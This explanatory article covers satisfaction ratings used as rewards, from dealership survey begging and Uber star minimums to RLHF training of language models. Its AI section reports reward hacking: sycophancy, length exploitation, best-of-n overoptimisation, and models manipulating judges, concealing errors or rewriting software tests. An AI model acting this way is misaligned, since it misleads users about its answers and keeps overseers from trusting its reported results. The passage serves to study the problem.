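# Satisfaction ratings as a reward for service workers and AI agents, and how chasing them distorts the service

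## How a satisfaction rating becomes a target

A satisfaction rating is the score a user gives after receiving a service, such as one to five stars for a driver, 0 to 10 for a car dealership, or a thumbs-up or heart for a chatbot's answer. Organisations collect these scores as a cheap way to hear from the people they serve. Many also use them to set bonuses, decide which workers keep getting work, and train AI systems. Workers then have a reason to raise the score, and training pushes AI systems to do the same, even in ways that do nothing for the user.

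A customer contacts her broadband company because her connection keeps dropping, and a human or software agent answers. At the end, the company asks her, "Was this useful?" She clicks yes, and the company stores her click with a record of the conversation. If the agent was a person, the company adds up the month's clicks and pays a bonus to everyone with more than 90 percent yes clicks. If the agent was a language model, a developer uses a large number of clicks to adjust the model to give more of the kind of answer that earned a yes. These clicks shape how the agent treats the next customer, who is asked the same question at the end.

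### Satisfaction and service quality

The customer gave her rating before she knew whether the connection would hold, so it recorded how she felt when the conversation ended. Service quality here means how much the service did for her, judged by outcomes: whether the line stopped dropping, and how much time and money the repair took her.

Customers who say they are satisfied have usually been served well, which is why companies ask them. A customer can tell when an agent has ignored her question, and she can often tell immediately that a fault has gone. Her rating is less reliable when she cannot check the answer or when the useful answer is unwelcome. She may well say she is satisfied if an agent assures her that the fault will clear by itself within a day, and she may say she is dissatisfied if the agent correctly traces it to the wiring in her house and tells her to hire an electrician.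 Her rating also reflects the price of her contract and the length of the queue, which the agent does not control.

So the rating is a proxy for what the company wants but cannot easily measure. Outcomes are hard to reward directly because they arrive late, cost money to trace, and depend on much besides the agent.

### Learning, selecting and rewarding

An organisation can use the stored clicks in three ways. It can learn from them, for instance by finding out which faults annoy people most. It can use them to choose which agents, product versions or answers to keep, based on which score highest. Or it can use them as a reward signal, by making pay or a training update depend on the score.

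When a company uses ratings only to learn about its service, the relation between ratings and quality stays more or less the same, because agents gain or lose nothing by their ratings and have no reason to seek high ones. Selecting agents by rating affects the scores even if no agent changes their behaviour. If the company keeps the top-scoring fifth of its agents without announcing that it would, the remaining group will have more of whatever raises scores, which includes skill but also charm, easy customers and luck. Rewarding high ratings also changes behaviour, because agents who know what the company rewards can pursue it.

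Christopher Hood, a scholar of public management at Oxford, made a similar distinction about government statistics. Business of Government (2013) summarised his argument that officials use performance numbers as background intelligence, as rankings, or as targets, and that the distortions depend on the use. British hospitals had a target for how soon a doctor saw patients after they arrived in the emergency room, but none for time spent in an ambulance. Critics claimed that patients therefore waited in ambulances parked outside. The University of Oxford's *Improving the Understanding and Use of Performance Indicators in Public Sector Management*, an account of the research by Hood's group, lists two further effects of targets. Organisations make less effort once they have met a target, and they hold back results this year so that next year's target will be lower. Both effects also apply to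 ratings. For example, an agent with a 97 percent rating and a target of 90 can be curt with the next caller and still meet the target.

Hood counts information that helps users choose a provider as intelligence. For a worker whose bookings depend on her star rating, though, that information serves to select who gets work, whatever the platform intended. But critics of the intelligence approach object that managers can ignore a number that has no consequences.

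### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The general problem is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who advised the Bank of England. Around 1970 he and a colleague there found a steady statistical relation between the amount of money the public held, incomes and interest rates. The Bank cited this finding as one reason to give up direct limits on lending, since it implied that interest rates alone could control money growth. Within a couple of years the relation broke down for broad money, the measure the Bank had preferred. Goodhart joked about the pattern in a paper on British monetary management for a July 1975 conference in Sydney, which the Reserve Bank of Australia published the next year. Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) gives the original wording, that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody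 puts pressure on it for purposes of control. The best-known version, that when a measure becomes a target it ceases to be a good measure, is usually attributed to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'*, a 1997 article on audit in British universities.

The slogan does not explain why the measure fails, and Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms.

*Regressional* Goodhart is the simplest variant. A rating equals quality plus noise, so picking the highest ratings selects for noise as well as quality. The agent of the month wins partly by having drawn cheerful customers. If quality and luck follow independent bell curves of equal spread across agents, the best guess for an agent who scores 20 points above average is that 10 of those points come from quality and 10 from luck. Every inexact measure has this problem, but *Embedded Agency* (2019), a work on the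 theory of goal-directed systems, treats it as the easiest variant to overcome, because a manager who knows how noisy the scores are can discount them accordingly.

*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selecting for a measure produces cases so extreme that the measure's usual relation to the goal no longer holds. In ordinary calls, the agents who apologise may also be the attentive ones, but an agent who apologises as much as possible spends the whole call apologising. This failure is harder to anticipate because data from ordinary calls don't show it.

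In *causal* Goodhart, somebody acts on a correlation and thereby breaks it. For example, long calls may get good ratings because hard faults take a long time to fix and leave people grateful. If a manager notices the correlation and orders everyone to lengthen their calls, the extra time is just padding.

*Adversarial* Goodhart requires a second party with its own aims. For example, an agent who wants the bonus closes the chat before an angry customer reaches the rating question. Manheim and Garrabrant include in this category a supposed case from colonial India, in which a bounty on dead cobras led people to breed cobras.

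Selection alone can produce the regressional and extremal variants of Goodhart's law, while the adversarial variant usually appears when the rating is rewarded. In practice the variants mix, and distinguishing them matters mainly because they need different remedies. For example, discounting ratings for noise doesn't stop an agent from closing chats early.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does damage. The paper proves that the outcome depends on the gap between measure and goal, especially on how often that gap is very large. A very high score still tends to come from something good if enormous gaps are vanishingly rare, but if they are merely uncommon, the very highest scores may come mostly from the gap.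 For a satisfaction rating, the everyday noise of customers' moods is therefore less of a worry than the existence of some trick that raises the score a great deal with little effort.

### What happens to the unmeasured part of the job

Economists came to the same problem through a puzzle about wages. Under the standard theory of the 1980s, employers should pay for measured performance, limited only by workers' dislike of risk, yet most employment contracts paid a fixed wage. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, traced the puzzle to the assumption that a worker has one task. Most workers have several, and paying for one of them affects where they direct their attention as well as how hard they work. Their leading example was a proposal to pay teachers by their students' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking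 and writing in favour of the basic skills on the test. Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who was caught in 1989 having passed test answers to her students to improve her performance rating.

Their sharpest result concerns a building contractor working on someone's home. The owner can measure whether the job is finished on time, but not the contractor's courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. They assume the job is worth nothing to the owner without these unmeasured qualities. They also assume that the contractor enjoys work up to a point, will do that much for a fixed wage, and finds an hour on one part of the job no harder than an hour on any other. Under a fixed wage, he doesn't mind how he divides his hours, so he will divide them as the owner asks. If the owner adds even a small bonus for speed, he spends every hour on speed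 and none on the unmeasured qualities, which makes the job worthless. The best contract therefore contains no bonus at all, even for a contractor who does not mind risk.

That conclusion leans heavily on its assumptions, and a more general version of the model shows what happens as they relax. With one measured and one unmeasured task, the best bonus rate on the measured task is proportional to

B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂ / C₂₂

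where B₁ and B₂ are the benefits to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task, C₁₂ is how much effort on one task raises the cost to the worker of further effort on the other, and C₂₂ is how fast the unmeasured task becomes tiring. When the tasks compete for time, C₁₂ is positive and the bonus should shrink, possibly to zero. When they help each other, C₁₂ is negative and the bonus should grow. A good deal of the disagreement about satisfaction bonuses comes down to this sign. If listening patiently to a customer is also how an agent finds the fault, rewarding the customer's pleasure pays for diagnosis as well. If patience is what an agent shows instead of diagnosing, it does not.

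Courtesy was the part of the building contractor's work that nobody could measure, but it is among the easiest things for a customer to score on a satisfaction survey. Under a survey, the quality of the repair becomes the neglected task instead.

Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, studied the closely related case in which an employer pays on a measure that differs from its actual objective. Such contracts generally fall short of the best possible incentives, even when workers are indifferent to risk, and the size of the shortfall depends on how the measure relates to the objective. The practical lesson from this literature is to weaken the incentive or find other tools. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) described moving from models of pay for performance to a broader view in which firms rely heavily on instruments other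 than money. One such instrument is job design. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that an employer does better to give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the others to a second, and to offer strong incentives only to the first. John Hauser, Duncan Simester and Birger Wernerfelt built a model specifically of satisfaction bonuses, which the next section discusses.

### A worked example

Some invented numbers make the argument concrete. Let s be the hours an agent spends solving customers' problems and p the hours spent being pleasant. Customer value, the thing the company wants, is

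V = 3√s + √p

and the satisfaction rating is

R = 2√s + 2√p.

Because of the square roots, each additional hour adds less than the one before. Solving problems counts three times as much as pleasantness toward value, but the two count equally toward the rating. Pleasantness adds to both, so an agent who is nice to customers is not cheating.

Suppose that without any reward the agent gives one hour to each activity, so V = 3 + 1 = 4. Now the company ties pay to R, and the agent works ten hours. He divides them so that another minute on either activity would raise the rating equally. Since s and p enter R in the same way, he spends five hours on each, and V = 3√5 + √5, or about 8.9. The best division for customers would make √s three times √p. He would then spend nine hours on problem-solving and one on the other activity, and V would be 9 + 1 = 10.

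In the next case, the agent can also spend g hours asking customers for top marks, which adds 2√g to the rating and nothing to value. All three activities now count equally in the rating, so each gets three hours and twenty minutes, and V drops to about 7.3.

| Situation | Solving (s) | Pleasant (p) | Asking (g) | Rating R | Value V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
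| Ten hours, divided for the customer | 9 | 1 | 0 | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Ten hours, divided for the rating | 5 | 5 | 0 | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| The same, when asking is possible | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 11.0 | 7.3 |

The agent produces more value in every rewarded row than in the unrewarded one. Even when he spends a third of his day begging for high ratings, he produces almost twice as much value as he did without the bonus, so a company that dropped the bonus because of the begging would make its customers worse off. But among the three ten-hour rows, the order by rating is the reverse of the order by value, so a company that used ratings to choose between three agents working in these ways would promote the one who produces the least value.

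The distortion can also be hard to notice. A manager who checked before and after the bonus, while asking was still impossible, would see rating and value both rise from 4 to 8.9. The rating would seem to track value perfectly, and the manager couldn't tell from those figures that the same ten hours could have produced a value of 10.

The value of the bonus depends on what the agent would have done without it. Eight well-divided hours without a bonus are worth as much as ten spent chasing the rating. If the agent can also ask customers for marks, five hours and twenty minutes are worth as much as those ten. If a salaried agent would work the full ten hours and divide them as his manager asked, the bonus only does harm, as in a milder version of Holmstrom and Milgrom's contractor example. A smaller bonus here would shorten the agent's day without changing how he divides it. A rule against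 asking for marks would help, bringing V back up from 7.3 to 8.9, and so would a rating that gave more weight to whether the problem stayed solved.

The example is crude. Real agents have some professional pride, and real customers sometimes mark down an agent who begs for a good rating, both of which would make the result less extreme.

### Training a language model on ratings

For a language model, the training algorithm plays the role that a bonus plays for a worker. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which starts from a model that can already write fluent text. The model first writes several responses to each of many requests, and people judge them, typically by choosing the better of two. Developers can also use feedback from ordinary users. OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT in its April 2025 update of GPT-4o, which a later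 section discusses.

People cannot read every response generated in training, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict people's judgements. It takes a request and a response and returns a numerical score. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard version, which uses the Bradley–Terry formula to turn the difference between two responses' scores into the probability that a person prefers one to the other. Equal scores mean an even chance, a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring response about a 73 percent chance, and a two-point lead gives it about 88 percent. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the choices people made.

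The language model, which researchers call the policy at this stage, then writes new responses. The reward model scores them, and the algorithm changes the policy slightly so that high-scoring responses become more likely. These steps repeat many times, mostly without a person reading the responses.

Developers add a penalty for moving too far from the starting point. The full objective is to maximise

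average reward − β × distance from the starting model

where the distance (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how much the probabilities of the policy's responses have changed, and β sets the price of change. At the optimum, the odds of one response against another equal their odds under the starting model, multiplied by e raised to the power of their score difference divided by β. With β at 1, a response that scores two points higher becomes about seven times as likely relative to its rival as it was before. With β at one half, it becomes about 55 times as likely.

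The penalty guards against extremal Goodhart. The reward model learned from responses like the starting model's, so its scores for very different text are unreliable. According to Wang and colleagues, higher reward typically goes with better responses early in training, but strong optimisation leads the policy to produce text unlike most of what the reward model has seen, where superficial features dominate the score. The penalty slows this drift, but it does much less about faults in how the reward model scores familiar kinds of text. If people in the original comparisons tended to favour a confident tone, tidy formatting or agreement with their views, the reward model has learned to score these highly, and the policy can exploit this while staying close to the starting model. One result is sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or of their interests.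 This is a form of reward hacking, in which the trained system finds ways to score well without doing what its designers wanted. Answer length is another case. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses it to illustrate causal Goodhart: if informative answers tend to be both long and good, a reward model may learn to score length itself, and selection then yields longer answers that are no better.

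A developer can also use the reward model without any further training. In best-of-n selection, the model writes n responses to a request, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. This still goes wrong when n is large. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, explains that more samples make it easier to find a strong response, but also easier to find one that exploits an error in the reward model. Suppose 30 percent of a model's responses are good, 1 percent are bad but get the highest scores because of such an error, and the rest are mediocre and score low. The top-scoring response out of ten is good about 88 percent of the time. Out of a hundred, it is good only about 37 percent of the time, because the hundred probably include at least one of the bad responses that score highest. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026)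 reports that in experiments, too, performance rises with n at first and then falls.

In theory, this decline is avoidable. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) observes that responses the original model would rarely write are the most likely to exploit the reward model. It presents a version of best-of-n that keeps the choice closer to what the original model would usually write, so that performance no longer falls as n grows. Like the penalty in RLHF, this method is weaker when the reward model wrongly scores something the original model does all the time.

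None of this requires a model to know that it is being scored. In 2022 *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* set aside adversarial Goodhart, in which a model deliberately manipulates the reward model, reasoning that the models in its experiments were not powerful enough to do this. It warned that its results might not hold for models that were. In 2026 Wang and colleagues listed manipulating the judge, concealing errors and rewriting software tests among the established forms of reward hacking.

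## Bonuses tied to customer surveys in car dealerships and shops

A car salesman on commission is paid when a customer buys a car. The manufacturer cares a lot about whether she 
returns for her next car or warns her friends away from the dealership, but the salesman cares less because he may well work somewhere else by then. To make salespeople care more, many manufacturers and retailers offer a bonus that depends on how customers answer a survey soon after the sale.

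Some of the better evidence for such bonuses comes from hotels. *An empirical investigation of an incentive plan that includes nonfinancial performance measures* (Banker, Potter and Srinivasan, 2000) followed 18 hotels run by one company over 72 months. Guests' satisfaction predicted the hotels' later financial results and provided information that past results did not. After the company introduced an incentive plan that included satisfaction, both satisfaction and financial performance improved. Other changes at the company may explain part of these improvements, but gaming alone is unlikely to explain the financial gain, because begging guests for high marks doesn't fill rooms. Boards seem to reason similarly about their chief executives, whose bonuses depend partly on customer satisfaction (O'Connell and O'Sullivan, 2011).

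### Paying staff to care about later sales

*Customer Satisfaction Incentives* (Hauser, Simester and Wernerfelt, 1994) models the salesman's short horizon formally. The firm wants to maximise its profit, while employees want to maximise their own expected utility and may care less than the firm about the long term. Customers decide how much to buy based on price, the firm's initial reputation and its employees' efforts. Some of that effort is ephemeral, like a persuasive pitch that helps only today's sale, and some is enduring, like finding the car that suits the customer. An employee with a short horizon puts too little into the enduring kind. The firm cannot observe how he divides his effort, but the customer experiences it, and her satisfaction is an early sign of future sales. If the employee's pay rewards the right weighted sum of sales and satisfaction, he will choose the efforts that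 maximise the firm's long-term profit, as *Internal Customers and Internal Suppliers* (1996), by the same three authors, describes the result.

A simplified model shows what determines the size of the bonus. Let b be the employee's enduring effort, which brings the firm b in later profit and for which he would need b²/2 in pay to be no worse off. Suppose his commission makes him value each sale as much as the firm does if he still works there when it happens, which has probability δ. The firm recovers the cost of this commission by lowering his fixed salary. Without a satisfaction bonus he chooses b = δ, while the best level for the firm is 1. A bonus at rate v on the satisfaction score raises his effort to δ + v, so with a perfect survey the firm would set v at 1 − δ to get the effort it wants.

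Real surveys contain luck, which makes the employee's income uncertain, and the firm has to compensate him for bearing that risk. If σ² is the variance of the error in the score and r measures how much he dislikes risk, the compensation comes to rv²σ²/2, and the best bonus rate is

v = (1 − δ) / (1 + rσ²)

For an employee with a 40 percent chance of staying, the best bonus rate is 0.6 if the survey has no error and 0.3 if rσ² equals 1. For an employee who is certain to stay, it is zero. The best rate therefore rises as employees become less likely to stay and falls as the survey gets noisier. The weight on satisfaction in the full model also depends on how precisely the firm can measure satisfaction and how much employees focus on the short term.

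This formula treats the error in the score as random, but an employee can also raise his score deliberately by begging for high marks. If begging takes effort in the same way as b does, he will beg more as the bonus grows, and the firm will have to pay him enough to make up for this useless work as well. The best rate then falls to (1 − δ) / (2 + rσ²), or from 0.3 to 0.2 in the example. On these assumptions, gaming is a reason to pay a smaller bonus but not to abolish it. The case for a bonus would be weaker if begging also annoyed customers, as it seems to.

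The 1996 article considers gaming when one department of a company rates another, as when marketing rates research and development. Hauser and colleagues warn that raters tend to report favourably on colleagues, who may return the favour with perks. They cite many cases in which marks on a five-point scale were uniformly high, the rated department learned who had given them, and management never questioned them. Their remedy is to make high marks a disadvantage to the rater. For example, management could hold a department to a higher standard if it rates all its internal suppliers excellent. A car buyer faces no such disadvantage when she gives a ten, which takes no more effort than a seven and pleases the man who sold her the car.

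The argument for the bonus also depends on customers noticing enduring effort by the time they fill in the survey. In *Learning from Service Experience Ratings*, Fay and Kozehgaran (2025) model customers who notice only part of it. They separate experience quality, such as friendliness, from credence quality, such as whether the mechanic actually fixed the brakes. Workers supply credence quality because they care about customers, but the survey lets the retailer see and reward only experience quality. Because of this multitask problem, even a survey that costs nothing to run can reduce profit when staff already care a great deal about their work.

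In their model, surveys can also become more valuable in trades like car repair as hidden quality matters more, because customers who already receive solid technical work may need only a little more friendliness to move from content to satisfied. Fay and Kozehgaran generally find surveys profitable when they are cheap, most customers appreciate the effort staff put into the experience, expectations are low and satisfied customers bring in a lot of later business. They recommend surveys with few reservations for restaurants and salons, where friendliness and speed are nearly the whole product. For repair shops, they advise against treating the score as a complete measure of the service, and suggest that reliably earning three stars out of five can be more profitable than spending heavily to reach five. These conclusions come from a model rather than from data on shops.

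### How staff raise the score

Many documented cases of gaming involve the net promoter score, created by Fred Reichheld of the consultancy Bain & Company. A company asks customers how likely they are, from 0 to 10, to recommend it to a friend. The score is the percentage who answer 9 or 10 (promoters) minus the percentage who answer 6 or below (detractors), so it ranges from −100 to 100. Other companies use a "top-box" score, the share of customers who choose the highest answer.

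Both methods make some improvements worth much more than others. Moving a customer from 8 to 9 raises the net promoter score as much as moving one from 6 to 7. Calming a furious customer enough to change their rating from 0 to 6 does not raise it. Suppose a dealership has 100 customers who, if asked, would honestly give 30 tens, 20 nines, 20 eights, 10 sevens, 10 fives and 10 twos. The table shows how different ways of raising the score change the figures.

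| What happens | Average | Net promoter score | Share giving 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 answer honestly | 7.8 | 30 | 30% |
| Pleading or a gift turns ten of the eights into tens | 8.0 | 40 | 40% |
| The unhappiest ten never get the survey | 8.4 | 44 | 33% |
| Only customers who would give 8 or more get the survey | 9.1 | 71 | 43% |
| The dealer solves the problems of the unhappiest ten, who then give 8 | 8.4 | 40 | 30% |

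The most familiar method is survey begging, or asking customers for high marks. In Harvard Business Review's *The dangers of linking pay to customer feedback* (2011), Rob Markey, a Bain partner who wrote a book on the score with Reichheld, described buying a luxury car. The salesman showed him the coming survey, circled two questions and explained that if even one customer gave less than a 10 on either, he could lose his status as a top seller, his access to the best cars and his chance of a bonus. Markey was happy with the car and wanted to give him tens anyway, but he trusted the salesman less afterwards.

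Asking customers for a positive evaluation may lower their satisfaction. Jones, Taylor and Reynolds (2014), in *The effect of requests for positive evaluations on customer satisfaction ratings*, compared people who imagined a salesperson making such a request with people who imagined no request. Those who imagined the request reported satisfaction of 6.82 on a nine-point scale, against 7.23 for the others, according to Dawn (2014). Jones and colleagues also found that the request made people less inclined to buy again or recommend the shop, but only if they tended to see events as under their own control.

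Salespeople may keep begging for tens because it works on real customers, even though it appeared to backfire in the experiment. Participants only imagined a salesman, so they had no reason to worry about his bonus. A real customer has just spent an hour with him and may give him the ten while thinking less of the dealership. If so, begging raises the score but lowers customers' satisfaction. The experiment cannot confirm this because nobody's pay depended on the answers.

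Who asks customers for praise, and what they ask for, also matters. In a field experiment, *Mere Measurement Plus* compared ordinary surveys with surveys that began by inviting customers to describe in their own words what had gone well. A year later, customers who had received the surveys with the added invitation had spent 8.25 percent more. The company was inviting praise, as the begging salesman does, but no employee was asking for a score.

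*Porsche's battle to improve customer service and the Net Promoter Score* (Moth, 2012) reports a talk by Nina Jones, Porsche's head of customer experience. Porsche wanted dealers to respond to all customer feedback within 24 hours, and found that cash was the most effective incentive. Jones said that tying bonuses to customer service had helped raise the net promoter score to 69.8, which she considered suspiciously high. Dealers had begun offering customers freebies in return for good scores. The response rate shot up at the end of the third quarter, as dealers did whatever they could to get customers to rate them online.

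A gift can raise the average score by improving the marks of people who would have answered anyway and by drawing responses from contented customers who would not have bothered. The extra responses can also make the survey look more trustworthy, since managers usually take a high response rate as a good sign. In Jones's view, the free gifts and inconsistent treatment damaged the brand. A gift benefits the customer, but it has nothing to do with how well the dealer looks after her car.

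Staff can also raise scores by keeping unhappy customers out of the survey. Enterprise, the car rental company whose approach inspired the net promoter system, telephoned customers and counted the share who said they were completely satisfied. It heard rumours that employees at a few branches were changing unhappy customers' phone numbers so that callers couldn't reach them. According to Bain & Company, Enterprise called this "speeding" and treated it as grounds for dismissal. Elsewhere, employees have recorded unhappy customers as having opted out of surveys.

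In the table, removing the ten unhappiest customers from the survey raises the net promoter score from 30 to 44. Solving their problems well enough that each gives an eight raises it only to 40, because they stop being detractors without becoming promoters. Removing them is also quicker, since changing a digit in a customer's phone number takes seconds and solving a problem may take an afternoon.

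Choosing whom to invite has the same effect on a larger scale and is harder to call cheating. In a shop, Markey watched a clerk circle the survey invitation on some customers' receipts and tell them that she would get an award if they mentioned her by name. She skipped other customers, though Markey doesn't say which ones. She falsified nothing, and every answer she collected may have been sincere. But if she invited only the customers in the table who would give at least an eight, her score would be 71 without any change in her service.

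### The dispute over linking the score to pay

The creators of the net promoter score blame these practices mainly on how companies use it. In a Bain & Company brief, Reichheld and Markey say that linking pay to the score early caused problems in virtually every situation they had studied. At one retailer, employees spent much of their time arguing about how the company collected and calculated the score. According to *Net Promoter®, Pay and Predictable (but Unintended) Consequences*, employees usually criticise the measure first, then explain away each low score, and eventually start coaching customers. In the worst cases, their managers suggest the coaching or approve ways to keep dissatisfied customers out of the survey database. Scores then rise without senior executives understanding why.

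Their position on pay has shifted somewhat. In 2011 Markey still wrote that most companies should eventually factor customer feedback into pay, from executives down to the staff who meet customers, once certain conditions were in place. A decade later, in Harvard Business Review, Reichheld and two colleagues called score-based bonuses for front-line staff an abuse by inexperienced users. They have objected throughout that people on such bonuses come to care more about the score than about learning to serve customers. They also think the best employees look after customers for the satisfaction of doing it, which money can't buy.

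Bain has a commercial interest in this argument. It co-owns the trademark and sells benchmarks, workshops and consulting built around the score, so it benefits if the fault lies with clients' bonus schemes rather than the survey question. But it is also advising clients against something many of them want to do. Its evidence comes from experience with clients and has no comparison group, and companies that hire consultants about their customer scores may have more trouble than most.

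Others in the trade disagree with Bain, for different reasons. Ipsos, a research company that also sells surveys, argues that staff pay should depend on customer scores because people try harder for a tangible reward, though it calls worries about gaming justifiable. John Goodman, vice chairman of a firm that sells customer-care measurement, noted in *NPS and customer experience* that Reichheld and his colleagues now accept that using the score to judge individual staff leads to pleading, bribery and manipulation. But he thought their new measure, which counts growth earned from existing customers, left some of the score's most severe practical problems unsolved.

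Porsche's experience suggests that pay may not be the main cause of score-chasing. According to Jones, the company had no incentive tied to the net promoter score, but local centres had unofficially introduced their own to improve their reputation with head office. As long as head office judged its dealers by the score, they had a reason to chase it and to reward their staff for doing so, even without an official bonus.

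### Remedies

Statistical noise is the easiest problem to reduce. If a salesman's customers are like the hundred in the table and 50 of them answer in a quarter, luck alone will typically move his net promoter score about 11 points in either direction. An employee whose bonus rises and falls with luck has some reason to think the scheme is arbitrary. Bain advises companies to wait until they have large samples and stable methods before tying bonuses to scores. It reports that at the brokerage Charles Schwab, even a different font size in the survey email could affect the results. Larger samples don't stop employees from begging for high scores, and they don't help much if staff choose which customers are surveyed.

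St. George Bank in Australia introduced survey-based rewards gradually. Its call-centre staff objected that many bad experiences came from products and policies they did not control. Its parent company, Westpac, therefore began by rewarding them for the number of surveys they collected. It added the score to their pay only after a year, when there were enough responses for staff to see that they could influence the results. Rewarding volume also discourages employees from hiding unhappy customers, because they lose credit for those surveys. This deterrent weakens once the score counts too, unless volume still makes up a substantial part of the reward. Bain & Company presents this as a success, but does not compare it with call centres that linked pay to the score immediately.

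Several companies have tried rules and checks. Bain recommends making it a firing offence to discuss scores with customers. The results of Jones and colleagues independently support discouraging such requests, though not dismissal in particular. One telecommunications company looks for suspicious patterns in its scores and audits the feedback. Forrester's *Drive Customer-Centric Employee Behavior With Rewards And Recognition* reports that the music retailer Guitar Center noticed that its satisfaction scores did not match customers' written comments, and changed its rewards to stop store staff from manipulating survey results. Asking customers whether an employee begged for a score works less well if they want to protect that employee. In a 2017 thread on the owners' forum Rennlist, a Porsche owner said that the survey now asked whether the dealer had requested a 10, and wrote, "Of course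 they did, but I have to lie."

The same owner liked the service advisers but disliked the receptionist, and saw no way to rate the receptionist poorly without hurting the advisers. Hauser and colleagues had recommended in 1994 that firms break satisfaction down by employee group, which would help here. They also recommended surveying former customers. A branch would find it harder to hide these customers if head office drew the sample from its own sales records.

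Jones said that Porsche would put less weight on the score by showing dealers only customers' written comments in future. Two months later, The Truth About Cars (2012), citing the magazine Der Spiegel, reported that pay for Porsche's sales staff in Germany would depend partly on customer satisfaction, and that the staff would get etiquette training from the Ritz-Carlton hotel company. By 2022 Porsche was piloting an "excitement index" that counts only customers whose expectations the company has exceeded, and planned to use it as a management tool from 2023. Like a top-box score, the index gives no credit for turning an unsatisfied customer into a satisfied one.

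A company can also check whether survey scores are meaningful by looking at what customers do. Bain & Company suggests tracking repeat purchases, referrals and repeat calls to service centres. A salesman can persuade a customer to give him a ten much more easily than he can persuade her to buy another car. But the customer may not need another car for years, and the salesman may have left by then, which is why the firm wanted to tie his pay to a survey.

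## Star ratings that decide whether drivers and freelancers keep working

A car salesman with poor survey scores may lose a bonus, but his manager also sees the rest of his work. Uber drivers, and freelancers who find clients through marketplaces such as Upwork, mostly have no such manager. The platform asks customers to rate them after each job and uses the ratings to decide who gets more work. *Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries* (Rosenblat and Stark, 2016), a study of Uber drivers, compares the passengers to middle managers.

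### Minimum scores

An Uber passenger can give the driver one to five stars. In the United States, Uber averages a driver's last 500 ratings and can block the driver from the app if the average falls below a minimum that varies by city. The minimum was 4.6 in leaked documents from 2015, according to the World Economic Forum's *Uber will start deactivating riders with low ratings* (2019). Uber (2023) told officials in Minnesota that it was 4.5 in Minneapolis and St Paul. Uber can also block passengers with low ratings, though it expected to block very few.

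These minimums are stricter than they appear. A driver who gets five stars from half his passengers and four from the other half averages 4.5. At a minimum of 4.6, a driver needs nine five-star ratings to make up for a single one-star rating. An occasional one-star rating barely affects an experienced driver, since one rating in 500 moves the average by less than a hundredth of a star. But Rosenblat and Stark report that some drivers got deactivation notices after low ratings on their last 25 or 50 trips. Three one-star ratings in 25 trips bring an otherwise perfect average down to 4.52.

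Drivers in that study complained that they could not get unfair ratings removed, but Uber now offers more protection. Under its *Colorado Deactivation and Suspension Policy* (2026), Uber warns drivers whose average is approaching the minimum. It excludes ratings from riders it considers overly negative or biased, and ratings given for things a driver can't control, such as traffic. Drivers who lose access may be able to regain it by taking a course. In Colorado, where state law regulates deactivation, they have 30 days to appeal and can submit evidence such as dashcam video, and Uber must normally decide within 14 days.

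Upwork condenses a freelancer's record into a Job Success Score, which appears once he has completed at least two contracts with two clients. Clients rate him publicly on qualities such as skill and communication. They also answer a private question, on a scale from 0 to 10, about how likely they are to recommend him, as in the net promoter score. Upwork's *How is my Job Success Score calculated?* gives the basic formula:

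(successful contracts − contracts with a negative outcome) / all contracts

Upwork calculates this score daily over the past 6, 12 and 24 months and displays the best of the three results. A failure counts twice, because it removes a success and adds a negative outcome. By this formula, a freelancer with 20 contracts scores 100 percent if all went well, 90 percent after one failure and 70 percent after three. Larger contracts also carry more weight. According to Upwork's *What is a Job Success Score?*, a score of 90 percent or more signals strong performance, and one below 79 percent can make new projects harder to get. A freelancer with a low score can therefore lose their income even if Upwork doesn't deactivate their account.

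### How ratings rose

Filippas, Horton and Golden (2022), in *Reputation Inflation*, found that average ratings rose over time in five online marketplaces. For one of these, a freelance marketplace, they analyzed more than five million transactions over more than ten years. *Picky Eaters Make For Better Raters* (2024) identifies it as oDesk, which later became Upwork. Its average rating rose from 3.74 stars at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, and the share of contracts with a five-star rating rose from 33 to 85 percent.

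Ratings might have risen because freelancers got better, so Filippas and colleagues used other evidence of clients' opinions to estimate how much of the increase was rating inflation. For ten months, the marketplace had asked clients for private feedback that neither the freelancer nor future clients would see. Over that period, average private scores fell while public scores for the same contracts rose. Of the clients who said privately that they would definitely not hire the freelancer again, 28.4 percent gave four or more stars in public. Almost no clients gave positive private feedback and a low public rating.

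The researchers also compared ratings with written comments. They trained a statistical model on comments from a short period early in the data to predict how many stars went with a given text, then used it to predict ratings from later comments. If clients had only become happier, their comments would have become warmer and the predicted ratings would have risen as much as the actual ones. The predicted ratings rose much less, and by this estimate inflation caused more than half of the increase over six years. Ratings also rose among clients who called the work "terrible", from an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 to 2.4 in 2015. If clients also became more polite in their comments, inflation was larger than estimated.

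The proposed cause is that giving a bad rating is unpleasant or risky for clients because it harms the freelancer. A client may feel guilty about making the freelancer lose future work, or worry that an angry freelancer will complain or refuse to cooperate. The freelancer couldn't retaliate with a bad rating, because the marketplace revealed both ratings at the same time.

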